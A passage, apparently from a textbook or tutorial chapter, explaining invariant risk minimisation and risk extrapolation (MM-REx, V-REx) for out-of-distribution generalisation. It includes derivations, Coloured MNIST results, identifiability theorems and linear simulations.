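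One can also find every solution. For weights v = (a, b), the condition in the domain with noise level s is

s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

In a single domain, the solutions form an ellipse, which includes the least-squares fit to that domain. For the equation to hold at both s = 10 and s = 20, the bracket and b² must each be 0. Then b = 0 and a is 0 or 1, so the only invariant predictors are Y = X₁ and the one that always outputs 0. Y = X₁ has the lower risk, so linear IRM recovers the mechanism of Y from two domains.

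With more inputs, each domain contributes an ellipsoid, and the intersection can have several separate pieces, one of which contains v = 0. The problem is therefore not convex, and the result of training can depend on the starting point.

The theorem applies to linear classifiers, and being optimal among these is an easier condition to satisfy than the original definition. If every feature is 0, for example, every linear classifier outputs 0 and is therefore optimal among linear classifiers, even if the mean of Y is 5 in one domain and 7 in another. The risk term in the objective normally eliminates this predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether it eliminates all such false solutions, and Kamath and colleagues later showed that it does not.

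### How heavy the penalty must be

IRMv1 matches the linear form of IRM only as λ tends to infinity, and the λ needed in practice can be very large. In the two-bit task, the penalty on the ERM predictor is 0.042 squared, or about 0.0018, in each training domain. The ERM predictor's total risk over the two domains is 0.436, compared with 0.75 for the digit-only predictor. The digit-only predictor therefore has the lower objective only when λ exceeds about 87.

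In the linear example, the weight on the spurious feature X₂ also shrinks slowly as λ grows. ERM gives X₂ a weight of 0.94. Minimising the IRMv1 objective exactly gives it a weight of about 0.46 at λ = 100, 0.23 at λ = 1,000 and 0.12 at λ = 10,000, so making λ ten times larger only about halves the weight. This is because a small weight b on X₂ lowers the risk in proportion to b, whereas the smallest penalty achievable with that weight grows only as b⁴. Some weight on X₂ therefore lowers the objective at any finite λ.

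Whether this remainder matters depends on the test domain. At λ = 1,000, the predictor has an error of 10.1 in the domain with s = 10 and do(X₂ = 0), close to the 10 for Y = X₁ and well below the 18.8 for ERM. If an intervention sets X₂ to one million, its error is still about 55 billion.

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model whose weight on each feature is the product of two trained numbers. A penalty that starts at second order in those numbers can reduce a spurious feature's weight to zero at a finite λ. A penalty that starts at fourth order, as IRMv1's does in this model under squared error, shrinks the weight continuously but leaves it nonzero at any finite λ.

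### The original experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on an extended version of the linear example, in which X₁ and X₂ each have ten dimensions. They varied three things, which gives eight set-ups:

- The noise that differs between domains is either the noise in Y or the noise in X₂.
- Hidden variables either do or do not affect X₁, Y and X₂.
- The learner sees either the original inputs or a scrambled version, in which each input is a linear mixture of the original ones.

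The experiment used 1,000 training samples from three domains, with noise levels of 0.2, 2 and 5, and used the domain at level 5 to choose λ. It then compared the weights estimated by IRM, ERM and ICP with the true ones. The weights on X₁ should match the mechanism of Y, and those on X₂ should be 0.

IRM gave the most accurate weights overall in every set-up, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP tended to reject most inputs, which gave small errors on X₂ but large ones on X₁. Only one of the eight set-ups meets all of ICP's assumptions, so the comparison with ICP is less informative than it looks. In the others, the noise in Y changes, hidden variables affect both X₁ and Y, or the true causes are not among the inputs. The results still show that IRM can work where ICP does not apply, including on scrambled inputs, which are a simple stand-in for pixels.

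The second experiment was Coloured MNIST. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the mean and standard deviation over ten runs:

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

IRM was about 17 percentage points less accurate than ERM in the training domains and about 50 points more accurate in the test domain, where it came within about six points of the greyscale model. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often Y was 1 at each value of the network's output. The curves for the three domains were closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they still differed, especially at extreme outputs. The researchers suspected that there were too few examples at those outputs to estimate the differences between domains.

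The IRM result depends on settings tuned on the test domain. According to Kamath and colleagues, the researchers tried random settings for IRM and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test domains was highest, but chose the ERM settings arbitrarily. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the search covered 50 trials and selected a λ of about 91,257, with a warm-up period of 190 iterations. IRMv1 can reach 66.9% with the right settings, but a user should not expect that accuracy in a real application, where the test domain is unavailable during tuning.

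Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random choices of settings and training data. IRMv1 generally had a much lower test risk than ERM, so its advantage does not come only from the tuning. The penalty made good networks more common, but they could not be identified from the training data, since the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective had a notably higher test risk than always predicting 0.

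### When ordinary training is enough

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students about when ERM is enough. One such case is when P(Y|X) is the same in every domain. They argue that this often holds when people label images, because the image then causes the label, through human judgement that is nearly deterministic and shared across domains. They contrast this with predicting the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray, where the image does not cause the label and P(Y|X) may change between domains.

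In the related realisable case, some predictor available to the learner has zero error in every domain, so it is also the best invariant predictor. Minimising the training error moves the learner towards it without needing a penalty, at least for inputs like those in the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues add that reaching invariance across all domains this way would take data from many domains.

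Coloured MNIST is not realisable, because a random 25% of the labels are flipped and so do not match the digit. Without those flips, the digit would determine the label exactly, and with unlimited data, colour could not lower the error. Because of the flips, the predictor with the lowest training risk uses colour.

Zero error is a safe guide only if the data rule out other predictors that also achieve it. With n examples and 2n input variables, a linear model can usually fit the training data exactly in many ways. In an example from the dialogue, Y equals a combination of its causes multiplied by one million, and the effects of Y are at least a million times larger than Y. Predicting Y from its causes therefore takes very large weights, while predicting it from its effects takes very small ones. Common training methods favour small weights, so they would use the effects, even though the relationship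 between Y and its effects differs tenfold between the two training domains. Invariance could help here, because only the regression on the causes is the same in both domains.

The penalty can do harm when the model is too simple. If Y = X² and X is symmetric around 0, the only invariant predictor proportional to X always outputs 0, even though X is the sole cause of Y. For models with too little capacity, Arjovsky and colleagues recommend using cross-validation to reduce λ and falling back on ERM.

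## Risk extrapolation: equal error in every domain

REx compares only the model's risk in each domain, a single number, whereas IRM compares the best classifier in each domain. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) assume that shifts at test time will be of the same kinds as the differences between training domains, but may be larger. If a model's risk rises from one training domain to the next, it will probably rise further when the same shift continues, whereas equal risk in every training domain leaves no such trend to continue.

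REx therefore aims to reduce the training risks and make them more alike. These aims conflict in the easiest domain, where lowering the risk widens the gap to the others, so REx may raise the risk there. In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, switching from the ERM predictor to the digit-only predictor more than doubles the risk in the easier training domain but cuts it in the test domain from 0.985 to 0.375.

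Equal risks are not enough on their own, since a predictor that always outputs 0 has a risk of 0.5 in every domain. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained networks on Coloured MNIST to reach similar risks in both training domains without minimising those risks. The best accuracy was almost the same whether they flipped 25% or 50% of the labels. At 50% the digit carries no information about the label, so the networks had evidently ignored it at 25% too. Networks saved at two points in training had learned opposite rules for predicting the label from the colour.

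### From group DRO to MM-REx

REx builds on group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to large neural networks. Group DRO minimises the worst-case risk over all mixtures of the training domains. If aₑ is the share of domain e in the mixture, the objective is

max Σₑ aₑRₑ, subject to Σₑ aₑ = 1 and aₑ ≥ 0 for every e

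A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the average risk is highest when all the weight is on the domain with the highest risk. Group DRO therefore minimises max Rₑ.

Group DRO works well when some mixture of the training data resembles the test data. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, and grouped the pictures by type of bird and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. With a strong penalty on large network weights, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group of test pictures, compared with 21.3% for ERM.

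In Coloured MNIST, however, colour predicts the wrong label for 10% to 20% of examples in every mixture of the two training domains. It is always more reliable than the digit, so group DRO does not penalise relying on it. Grouping the examples by colour and label would allow mixtures in which colour is usually wrong, but this requires knowing in advance that colour is the misleading cue.

Minimax REx (MM-REx) keeps the domains as they are and lets the weights go below zero, down to a limit L:

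max Σₑ aₑRₑ, subject to Σₑ aₑ = 1 and aₑ ≥ L for every e

To find the maximum, first give each of the m domains the lowest allowed weight, L. The weights then add up to mL, which leaves 1 − mL to distribute. All of this should go to the domain with the highest risk, because moving any of it elsewhere would lower the sum. The objective is therefore

(1 − mL) · max Rₑ + L · Σₑ Rₑ

For risks of 0.2 and 0.4 with L = −1, the extrapolated risk is 3 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6. The harder domain has a weight of 2 and the easier one a weight of −1. The risk rises by 0.2 from the easier domain to the harder one, and another rise of the same size would bring it to 0.6.

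Setting L = 0 gives group DRO. As Xie and colleagues point out, ERM belongs to the same family. At L = 1/m, every domain must have the same weight, so the objective is the average risk. One can also write the objective as

average risk + (1 − mL) · (highest risk − average risk)

ERM ignores the gap between the highest and the average risk, group DRO counts it once, and MM-REx counts it more than once.

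The two-bit task shows what lowering L does. A weight of L on the easier domain (β = 0.1) and 1 − L on the harder one (β = 0.2) gives the same risk as a domain where the colour is wrong with probability β = 0.2 − 0.1L. The table shows the risks of the best predictor under each objective, with half the squared error as the loss:

| Method | Highest β considered | Risk at β = 0.1 | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.9 |
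|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Group DRO (L = 0) | 0.2 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.834 |
| MM-REx, L = −1 | 0.3 | 0.230 | 0.279 | 0.621 |
| MM-REx, L = −2 | 0.4 | 0.295 | 0.318 | 0.478 |
| MM-REx, L = −3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

In the rows for group DRO and MM-REx, the solution is the best predictor for the highest β considered. At β = 0.5 the colour gives no information about the label, so the best predictor uses only the digit. Lowering L further doesn't change the solution, because the risks are already equal. At L = −1 the size of the prediction still depends on the colour, but its sign depends only on the digit, so the accuracy is 75% at every β.

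### The flat risk plane

This calculation relies on risk being linear in the data distribution. The risk is an average of the losses on all possible examples, weighted by P(X, Y). If each domain is a point in the space of distributions and its risk is the height above that point, the heights for two domains define a line, and those for three define a plane. Group DRO considers only the region between the training domains. MM-REx also considers points outside that region, reaching further out as L decreases. Making the training risks equal makes the plane horizontal, so the risk stays the same however far a domain lies from the training domains in the directions the plane covers.

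The training domains determine which directions the plane covers. With m domains, it covers at most m − 1 directions, however many inputs there are. We cannot infer from a flat plane how risk will change under a shift that doesn't appear even slightly in the training domains, such as a change of handwriting in Coloured MNIST.

Some points on the plane do not correspond to any real domain. At L = −10, the harder domain in the two-bit task extrapolates to β = 1.2, which would mean that the colour is wrong 120% of the time. An example in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* shows that the same L can give valid probabilities in one direction and impossible ones in another. It has two independent binary inputs. The first is 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6, the second is 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and each of the four combinations is a training domain. At L = −½, the extrapolated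 probability reaches 0.8 for the first input and 1.7 for the second.

Even when the MM-REx objective does not equal the risk in any possible domain, it is still an upper bound on the risk in every real domain that the allowed weights can produce, because including impossible domains cannot lower the maximum. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) proves a similar bound for a different invariance penalty. However, MM-REx may lose accuracy by guarding against domains that cannot exist. Negative weights can also make training harder, because subtracting one convex risk from another may not give a convex function.

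For linear models with squared error, minimising a weighted sum of risks with some negative weights can be exactly equivalent to minimising a worst-case risk. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) studies domains that differ in the noise acting on the variables, where one reference domain has the weakest noise in every direction. With two equally weighted domains and one setting of the paper's method, the objective is twice the risk in the noisier domain minus the risk in the reference domain, which is MM-REx with L = −1. Shen et al. prove that the solution minimises the worst-case risk over all test domains whose noise is no stronger than the level given by extrapolating the noise in the same way. If an input's noise has mean zero and variance 1 in one domain and 10 in the other, the guarantee covers variances up to 2 × 10 − 1 = 19.

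If that noise is Gaussian, subtracting the narrow distribution from twice the wide one gives negative probabilities for noise values near zero. This is harmless here because the squared error of a linear predictor depends only on averages of squares and products, and an ordinary distribution with a variance of 19 gives the same averages as the extrapolated one.

Another example from Shen and colleagues shows why exactly equal risks may not be the best target. Y equals 2X plus noise, a hidden factor affects both variables, and one of two training domains adds a disturbance to X. Only the causal slope of 2 has the same risk in both domains. The errors depend on how strong the disturbance is in the test domain:

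| Method | Slope | Error at 2 times the training disturbance | Error at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 0.95 | 1.44 |
| MM-REx, L = −1 | 2.14 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Equal risks | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Here "times" refers to the mean square of the disturbance. MM-REx with L = −1 does best at the moderate shift, and the predictor with equal risks does best at the large one. Choosing L therefore means judging how much larger the test shifts will be than the training shifts.

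### V-REx

Variance REx (V-REx) replaces the maximum with a penalty on the variance of the risks:

Σₑ Rₑ + λ · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

At λ = 0 this is ERM with equal amounts of data from each domain. The variance is the average squared distance of the risks from their mean, but one can also write it in terms of the differences between domains. For domains i and j,

(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)² = Rᵢ² + Rⱼ² − 2RᵢRⱼ

V-REx penalises the variance of the risks across the training domains. This variance is half the mean squared difference between two domains' risks, because averaging the squared difference over all pairs, including each domain with itself, gives twice the average squared risk minus twice the square of the average risk. For two domains with risks of 0.2 and 0.4, the variance is 0.01, so the objective, which is the sum of the risks plus λ times their variance, is 0.6 + 0.01λ.

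V-REx also gives some domains negative weights, although its formula does not show them. In a step of gradient descent, the gradient of domain e's risk has the weight

1 + (2λ/m) · (Rₑ − average risk)

With λ = 100 and risks of 0.2 and 0.4, V-REx gives the domains weights of −9 and 11, so training pushes up the risk in the easier domain. If the gap shrinks to 0.01, the weights become 0.5 and 1.5, and training pushes both risks down. MM-REx with L = −1 keeps weights of −1 and 2 until the order of the risks changes, then swaps them. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective, and suspect its smoother gradients are the reason.

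Both forms require equal risks in the limit. Suppose the highest and lowest risks differ by ε > 0. For negative L, the MM-REx objective equals the highest risk plus |L| times the sum of every domain's distance below it. That sum is at least ε, so the objective tends to infinity as L tends to minus infinity. The variance of the risks is at least ε²/(2m), so the V-REx objective tends to infinity with λ. Only predictors with equal risks keep a finite objective, and the one with the lowest risk minimises it. Under further assumptions, this predictor is the causal mechanism of Y.

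In the two-bit task, V-REx gives the same predictor as MM-REx with L = −1 when λ is about 123, and the same as L = −2 when λ is about 436. MM-REx stops using colour completely at L = −3, but V-REx never does at a finite λ, because its penalty shrinks as the risks converge. V-REx's remaining use of colour is small when λ is large. At λ = 10,000, its risk in the test domain is about 0.38, compared with 0.375 for the digit-only predictor.

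Wang and colleagues find the same gradual shrinking in their model when a predictor that always outputs 0 has the same risk in every domain. If that risk differs between domains, the V-REx penalty can encourage the use of a feature. This happens when the feature is most strongly related to Y in the domains where the risk without it is highest, because using it brings the risks closer together.

L and λ are hard to choose in advance. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, suggest treating the domains as random draws from a population and minimising a high percentile of the risk, such as the 90th. They estimate the distribution of risks from the training domains and smooth it so that it extends beyond the highest training risk. If the distribution is normal, each percentile is the average risk plus a multiple of the standard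 deviation. For two domains, MM-REx has exactly this form, with a multiple of 1 − 2L. At L = −1 the multiple is 3, which corresponds to about the 99.9th percentile. Two domains are too few to estimate such a percentile reliably, so the percentile interpretation is more useful for datasets with many domains, such as iWildCam, a collection of animal pictures with 243 camera traps as training domains.

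Researchers now also apply V-REx to the internal activations of language models. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses it to look for a direction in these activations that represents a concept similarly well in every training domain. The paper compares V-REx with an IRM penalty and with a penalty, which it calls group DRO, on the gap between the worst and the average loss. If this penalty is proportional to the gap, a weight of 1 gives group DRO and any larger weight gives MM-REx.

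### Robustness to covariate shift

Under covariate shift, IRM does not favour any other predictor over the one ERM finds. REx can still change the result, because a model that makes more errors on some inputs than on others has different risks in domains with different mixes of inputs.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* illustrates this with two kinds of input, COSTLY and CHEAP, which the model has to name without being able to tell them apart. An input is COSTLY with probability q, which varies between domains. The model answers CHEAP with probability p and COSTLY otherwise. (The paper describes p as the probability of answering COSTLY, but its formula fits the opposite reading.) A correct answer costs nothing, answering COSTLY for a CHEAP input costs u, and answering CHEAP for a COSTLY input costs v. The risk is

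R = (1 − p)(1 − q)u + pqv

Let u = 1 and v = 3, with q = 0.4 and q = 0.6 in the two training domains. In the pooled data q is 0.5, so always answering COSTLY has a risk of 0.5 and always answering CHEAP has a risk of 1.5. ERM therefore always answers COSTLY. The risk is independent of q only if the two kinds of error have the same expected loss, (1 − p)u = pv, which gives p = u/(u + v) = 0.25.

| Method | p | Risk at q = 0.4 | Risk at q = 0.6 | Worst-case risk over all q |
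|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| REx | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Group DRO gives the same solution as ERM because always answering COSTLY is best in both training domains. MM-REx switches to p = 0.25 once L is below −0.75, when the extrapolated domains include some with q below 0.25. Most inputs in those domains are CHEAP, so always answering COSTLY gives a high average loss.

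Whether this protection is worthwhile depends on the test domains. The ERM rule has risk 1 − q, so REx does worse than ERM whenever q is above 0.25, which includes both training domains. A model that could recognise the inputs would not need this trade-off, since it could have zero risk at every q. The protection therefore benefits models with too little capacity or data to do well on all inputs.

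In another example from the same paper, the input X can be 0, 1 or 2 and the label Y is binary. The second domain differs from the first in how often Y is 1 when X = 2. The third differs from the first by making X = 0 twice as common and X = 1 correspondingly rarer. Equal risk in the first two domains requires the loss at X = 2 to be the same for both labels, so the model must predict a probability of 0.5 there. Equal risk in the first and third requires the average loss at X = 0 to match the average loss at X = 1. This helps if the model has neglected one of these inputs, because matching the losses shifts capacity towards that input. But if the labels at X = 0 are noisier, the only way to match the losses is to predict worse at X = 1. The risks alone do not show which situation holds.

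### Results on Coloured MNIST

Krueger and colleagues tested both forms of REx on Coloured MNIST with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM, replacing only the penalty. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
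| Group DRO | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |

IRM had reached 66.9% on the test domain and ERM 17.1%. The large difference between group DRO and MM-REx supports using negative weights, since the two objectives differ only in L. The results for REx and IRM are too close to rank the methods. They are also optimistic, because the shared settings were tuned on the test domain.

The researchers also varied the V-REx penalty and plotted the risk against the strength of the link between colour and label. Larger penalties made the line flatter. A penalty weight of 100 gave the lowest worst-case risk over the two training domains, so group DRO would select that model. Penalty weights above 100 raised the training risks further but made performance more consistent across domains.

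Xie and colleagues tested networks on nine domains, in which the colour was wrong in 10% to 90% of cases, and recorded the best accuracy each network reached during training. They then repeated the training with half of the labels flipped, which removes the digit's information, to measure how much each network had learned from the digit. V-REx and IRM did much better when the digit was informative, but ERM and group DRO did not. V-REx can therefore learn to use the digit, but the experiment doesn't show whether a user could find the right model, because choosing the best moment in training requires test data.

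In a later comparison, Eastwood and colleagues trained each method from random weights and again from a network that had already had some ERM training. They tried five penalty weights for each method. The test accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | From random weights | After ERM training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9 ± 1.5 | 27.9 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 27.3 ± 0.9 | 29.0 ± 1.1 |
| IRM | 52.5 ± 2.4 | 69.7 ± 0.9 |
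| V-REx | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 71.6 ± 0.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 72.1 ± 0.7 | – |

V-REx nearly matched the greyscale model when it started from a network already trained with ERM, but it was only slightly better than guessing when it started from random weights. Its success therefore depends heavily on when the penalty starts.

### Equal risk as a definition of fairness

Several researchers have also proposed equal risk as a definition of fairness. The domains are then groups of people, such as men and women, and equal risk means that a model has the same average loss for each group. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) lists absolute and squared differences between group risks among the common measures of unfairness. With two groups, adding the absolute difference to the average risk gives MM-REx, and adding the squared difference gives V-REx.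 *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) uses a similar objective, which penalises deviations of individual risks from their average.

A model can equalise risk by doing worse on the easiest group, and how to judge such a model depends partly on its purpose. In fairness, the goal is equal risk among the known groups, and a model that harms one group without helping another may be a poor way to reach it. In REx, doing worse in a training domain is acceptable if it lowers the risk in an unseen domain.

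## When equal risk recovers the causal mechanism

A predictor that follows the causal mechanism often has the same risk in every domain. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) proves this for cross-entropy in one family of models. REx relies on the converse, that a predictor with equal risks follows the causal mechanism, and this needs further conditions, since a predictor that always outputs 0 can have equal risks too. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives two theorems that supply them. Both concern the exact form of REx, which picks the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal. They share three assumptions:

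1. The inputs include every direct cause of Y.
2. The domains differ only by interventions on the inputs, so the mechanism of Y is the same in all of them.
3. Y is equally predictable at every input value. In other words, a predictor that knows the mechanism of Y has the same expected loss at every x.

Invariant causal prediction makes similar assumptions. The third assumption matters for REx because interventions on the inputs change how often each input value occurs. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 1 when X = 0 and variance 4 when X = 1. The causal predictor then has a squared error of 1 in the domain do(X = 0) and 4 in the domain do(X = 1). No predictor can get below 4 in the second domain, so to equalise the errors REx has to raise the error in the first domain to 4, by predicting a value about 1.7 away from the mean of Y at X = 0. This makes the predictions at X = 0 worse without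 improving those at X = 1.

### Theorem 1: three interventions on each input

The first theorem covers linear models with squared error. It states that if the domains include three distinct interventions do(Xⱼ = x) for each input Xⱼ, the only linear predictor with equal risk in every domain is the causal mechanism of Y.

Let the mechanism be Y = γ·X + ε, where ε is noise, and let the predictor be β·X. The vector α = γ − β contains the errors in the weights. The proof assumes that some weights are wrong and derives a contradiction:

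1. The prediction error is Y − β·X = α·X + ε.
2. Among the inputs with wrong weights, choose an Xⱼ that has no effect, direct or indirect, on any of the others. One must exist because the causal graph has no cycles.
3. Under do(Xⱼ = x), the prediction error is αⱼx + S, where S is the sum of ε and the terms αᵢXᵢ for the other inputs. The intervention affects none of the inputs that appear in S, so S has the same distribution for every x.
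4. The risk is therefore αⱼ²x² + 2αⱼE[S]x + E[S²].
5. Since αⱼ is not 0, this is a parabola in x, and a parabola takes any given value at most twice. The risks at three distinct values of x cannot all be equal.

So all the weights must be correct. The correct weights give equal risks because the prediction error is then ε, which has the same variance in every domain. The theorem requires 3p domains for p inputs. Unlike ICP, it requires only that the risks match.

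Two interventions per input may not be enough. Suppose Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = Y + M, where X₁, N and M have variance 1, and the predictor is aX₁ + bX₂. Under do(X₂ = x), its risk is (1 − a)² + 1 + b²x². The risks at x = 1 and x = −1 are the same for every b, so requiring equal risk across these two domains does not constrain b. If the domain do(X₂ = 2) is added, the risks are equal only when b = 0.

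Eastwood and colleagues extend the result to other interventions and need only the mechanism of Y to be linear. If the variables have mean zero, adding a constant z to Xⱼ raises the risk by αⱼ²z² compared with a domain without the shift, so one such domain per input is enough, as is one change in the size of each input's noise. They add that only the effects of Y need interventions. Once the weights on the effects are 0, minimising the risk is ordinary regression on the remaining inputs, which finds the causal weights unless some of those inputs are redundant.

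They also state that one intervention do(Xⱼ = z) per input, with z ≠ 0, is enough if there is also a domain without interventions. Their argument relies on REx choosing the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are equal across domains. The argument works when Y has one effect among the inputs, but it can fail when Y has two, because fixing one effect leaves the other informative about Y. Suppose Y is pure noise with variance 1, and X₂ and X₃ each equal Y plus independent noise of variance 1. Y has no causes, so the causal predictor always outputs 0 and has a risk of 1. The predictor 0.533(X₂ + X₃) has a risk of 0.573 in the domain without interventions, under do(X₂ = 0.5) and under do(X₃ = 0.5). REx would therefore use the effects of Y. Theorem 1 avoids this problem by requiring three interventions on each input.

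### Theorem 2: every intervention on the inputs

The second theorem does not assume linearity. The predictor can be any function that outputs a probability distribution for Y. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy, which means that the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted distribution is the true one. The theorem states that REx selects the mechanism of Y if the domains include every possible intervention on the inputs.

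The proof first shows that the causal mechanism has the same risk in every domain. In each domain, Y follows the distribution that the mechanism predicts given the values of Y's direct causes. By the third assumption, the expected loss is the same for all values of the causes, so the risk does not depend on how often each value occurs.

The second step rules out every other predictor. Suppose a predictor g has equal risks across domains but differs from the mechanism at some input x. In the domain do(X = x), every example has the input x, and Y follows the distribution given by the mechanism. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, g has a higher risk there than the mechanism. Each predictor's risk is the same in every domain, so g has a higher risk everywhere, and REx selects the mechanism.

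This step needs a separate domain for each possible input. Continuous inputs would require uncountably many domains, so no dataset can meet the condition. With m training domains, equal risk imposes only m − 1 equations, and a neural network can satisfy these in many ways. The theorem shows that equal risk can identify a nonlinear mechanism in principle, but it does not establish how many domains would be enough in practice.

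This result also doesn't show that equalising risk has an advantage over minimising the worst-case risk. Any other predictor g does worse than the mechanism in some domain do(X = x), so the mechanism also has the lowest worst-case risk over the same set of domains. ERM can still fail, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each domain. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a dataset drawn almost entirely from the training domains of Coloured MNIST, with a tiny fraction from every other possible domain. ERM would still learn to use colour on this dataset.

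### Which variances change

With only a few domains, the result depends on what differs between them. In the model Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = Y + M, the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has the error

Y − aX₁ − bX₂ = (1 − a − b)X₁ + (1 − b)N − bM

The three terms on the right are independent and have mean zero, so the risk is

R = (1 − a − b)²·var(X₁) + (1 − b)²·var(N) + b²·var(M)

Each variance has a nonnegative coefficient. If some variances rise from one domain to the next and none fall, the risks are equal only if the coefficient of every rising variance is 0. The table shows what this implies when all the variances are 1 in the first domain. The last two columns give the weights REx selects.

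| Variances that rise | Equal risk requires | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| M only | b = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X₁ only | a + b = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ and M | a = 1 and b = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| N only | b = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁ and N | a = 0 and b = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N and M, or all three | b = 0 and b = 1 | – | – |

When only the noise in X₂ changes, any use of X₂ makes the risk change too. REx therefore drops X₂, and minimising the remaining risk gives a = 1, the causal predictor. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) defines an invariant model as one with equal squared error in every domain. It gives a similarly favourable example with two inputs, in which a regression on the cause has a risk of 1 in both domains and regressions on the other sets of inputs have unequal risks.

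When only X₁ changes, equal risk allows any weights that add up to 1. The risk is then (1 − b)²·var(N) + b²·var(M), which is lowest at b = var(N)/(var(N) + var(M)). ERM gives the same weights, since the best regression on both inputs is the same in every such domain. Eastwood and colleagues' analysis of this case puts all the weight on whichever input has the smaller noise, but with unit variances that gives a risk of 1, while equal weights give 0.5. Equal weights also appeared in the ICP example, where they did worse than the causal predictor in a domain that set X₂ to 0. This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the training domains include no intervention on X₂.

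When only N, the noise in Y, changes between domains, REx selects the anti-causal predictor, Y = X₂. Its error is −M, where M is the measurement noise in X₂ and does not depend on N. The causal predictor's error is N, so its risk changes between domains and REx rejects it.

If all three variances double, the risk of every linear predictor doubles. No predictor can then have equal risks, because they would have to be zero, which is impossible. V-REx still has a solution, since it penalises the variance of the risks instead of requiring it to be 0. As λ grows, its weights stay at a = b = 0.5, as in ERM.

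The table assumes that no variance falls. If one rises while another falls, their effects on the risk can cancel. Suppose var(X₁) rises from 1 to 2 while var(M) falls from 2 to 1, with var(N) = 1 in both domains. The predictor X₁ + 0.25X₂ then has a risk of 0.75 in both domains, lower than the causal predictor's risk of 1, so REx doesn't select the causal predictor even though the domains change both inputs. A third domain that changes only the noise in X₂ would prevent this cancellation.

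*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) uses the difference in risk between two domains to find causal weights, and shows why an ordering of the domains also helps training. If one domain is at least as variable as the other, this difference is a convex function of the weights. In the three-variable model, it is a sum of squares, each multiplied by the change in one variance, so the ordering also prevents the terms from cancelling.

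### The running example

In the original linear example, X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance s, while the noise in X₂ has variance 1. The risk is

R = s·[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

The risks at s = 10 and s = 20 are equal only if the bracket is 0, which gives b = 1 and a = 0. REx therefore selects Y = X₂, whereas IRM selects the causal mechanism, Y = X₁. In V-REx, increasing λ moves the weight on X₂ from 0.94, its value under ERM, towards 1, which is further from the causal value of 0.

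The risks in several test domains show what this choice gains and loses:

| Test domain | ERM | Y = X₁ (IRM) | Y = X₂ (REx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 10 | 0.92 | 10 | 1 |
| s = 20 | 0.96 | 20 | 1 |
| s = 1,000 | 4.8 | 1,000 | 1 |
| s = 10 and do(X₂ = 0) | 18.8 | 10 | 20 |

REx protects against the shift seen across the training domains, since its risk is 1 at every s. But when an intervention sets X₂ to 0, REx does worse than ERM. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that equal-risk methods suit users who want stable performance, while methods based on an invariant function, such as IRM, suit those who want to find the causes of Y. In this example, equal risk gives stable performance only if the mechanism of X₂ stays the same.

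### Simulations

Krueger and colleagues tested REx on the eight linear tasks that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed for IRM, with seven runs of each. In every task, the variance of X₁ differs between domains, and so does the noise in either X₂ or Y. According to the table of cases, REx should find the causal weights when the noise in X₂ differs and fail when the noise in Y does.

The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated weights in the tasks without hidden variables or scrambled inputs. The last column is for a version of REx that tries to correct for differences in noise by subtracting the variance of Y from each domain's risk.

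| Noise that varies | Weights on | IRM | REx | REx with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ | X₁ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| X₂ | X₂ | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Y | X₁ | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
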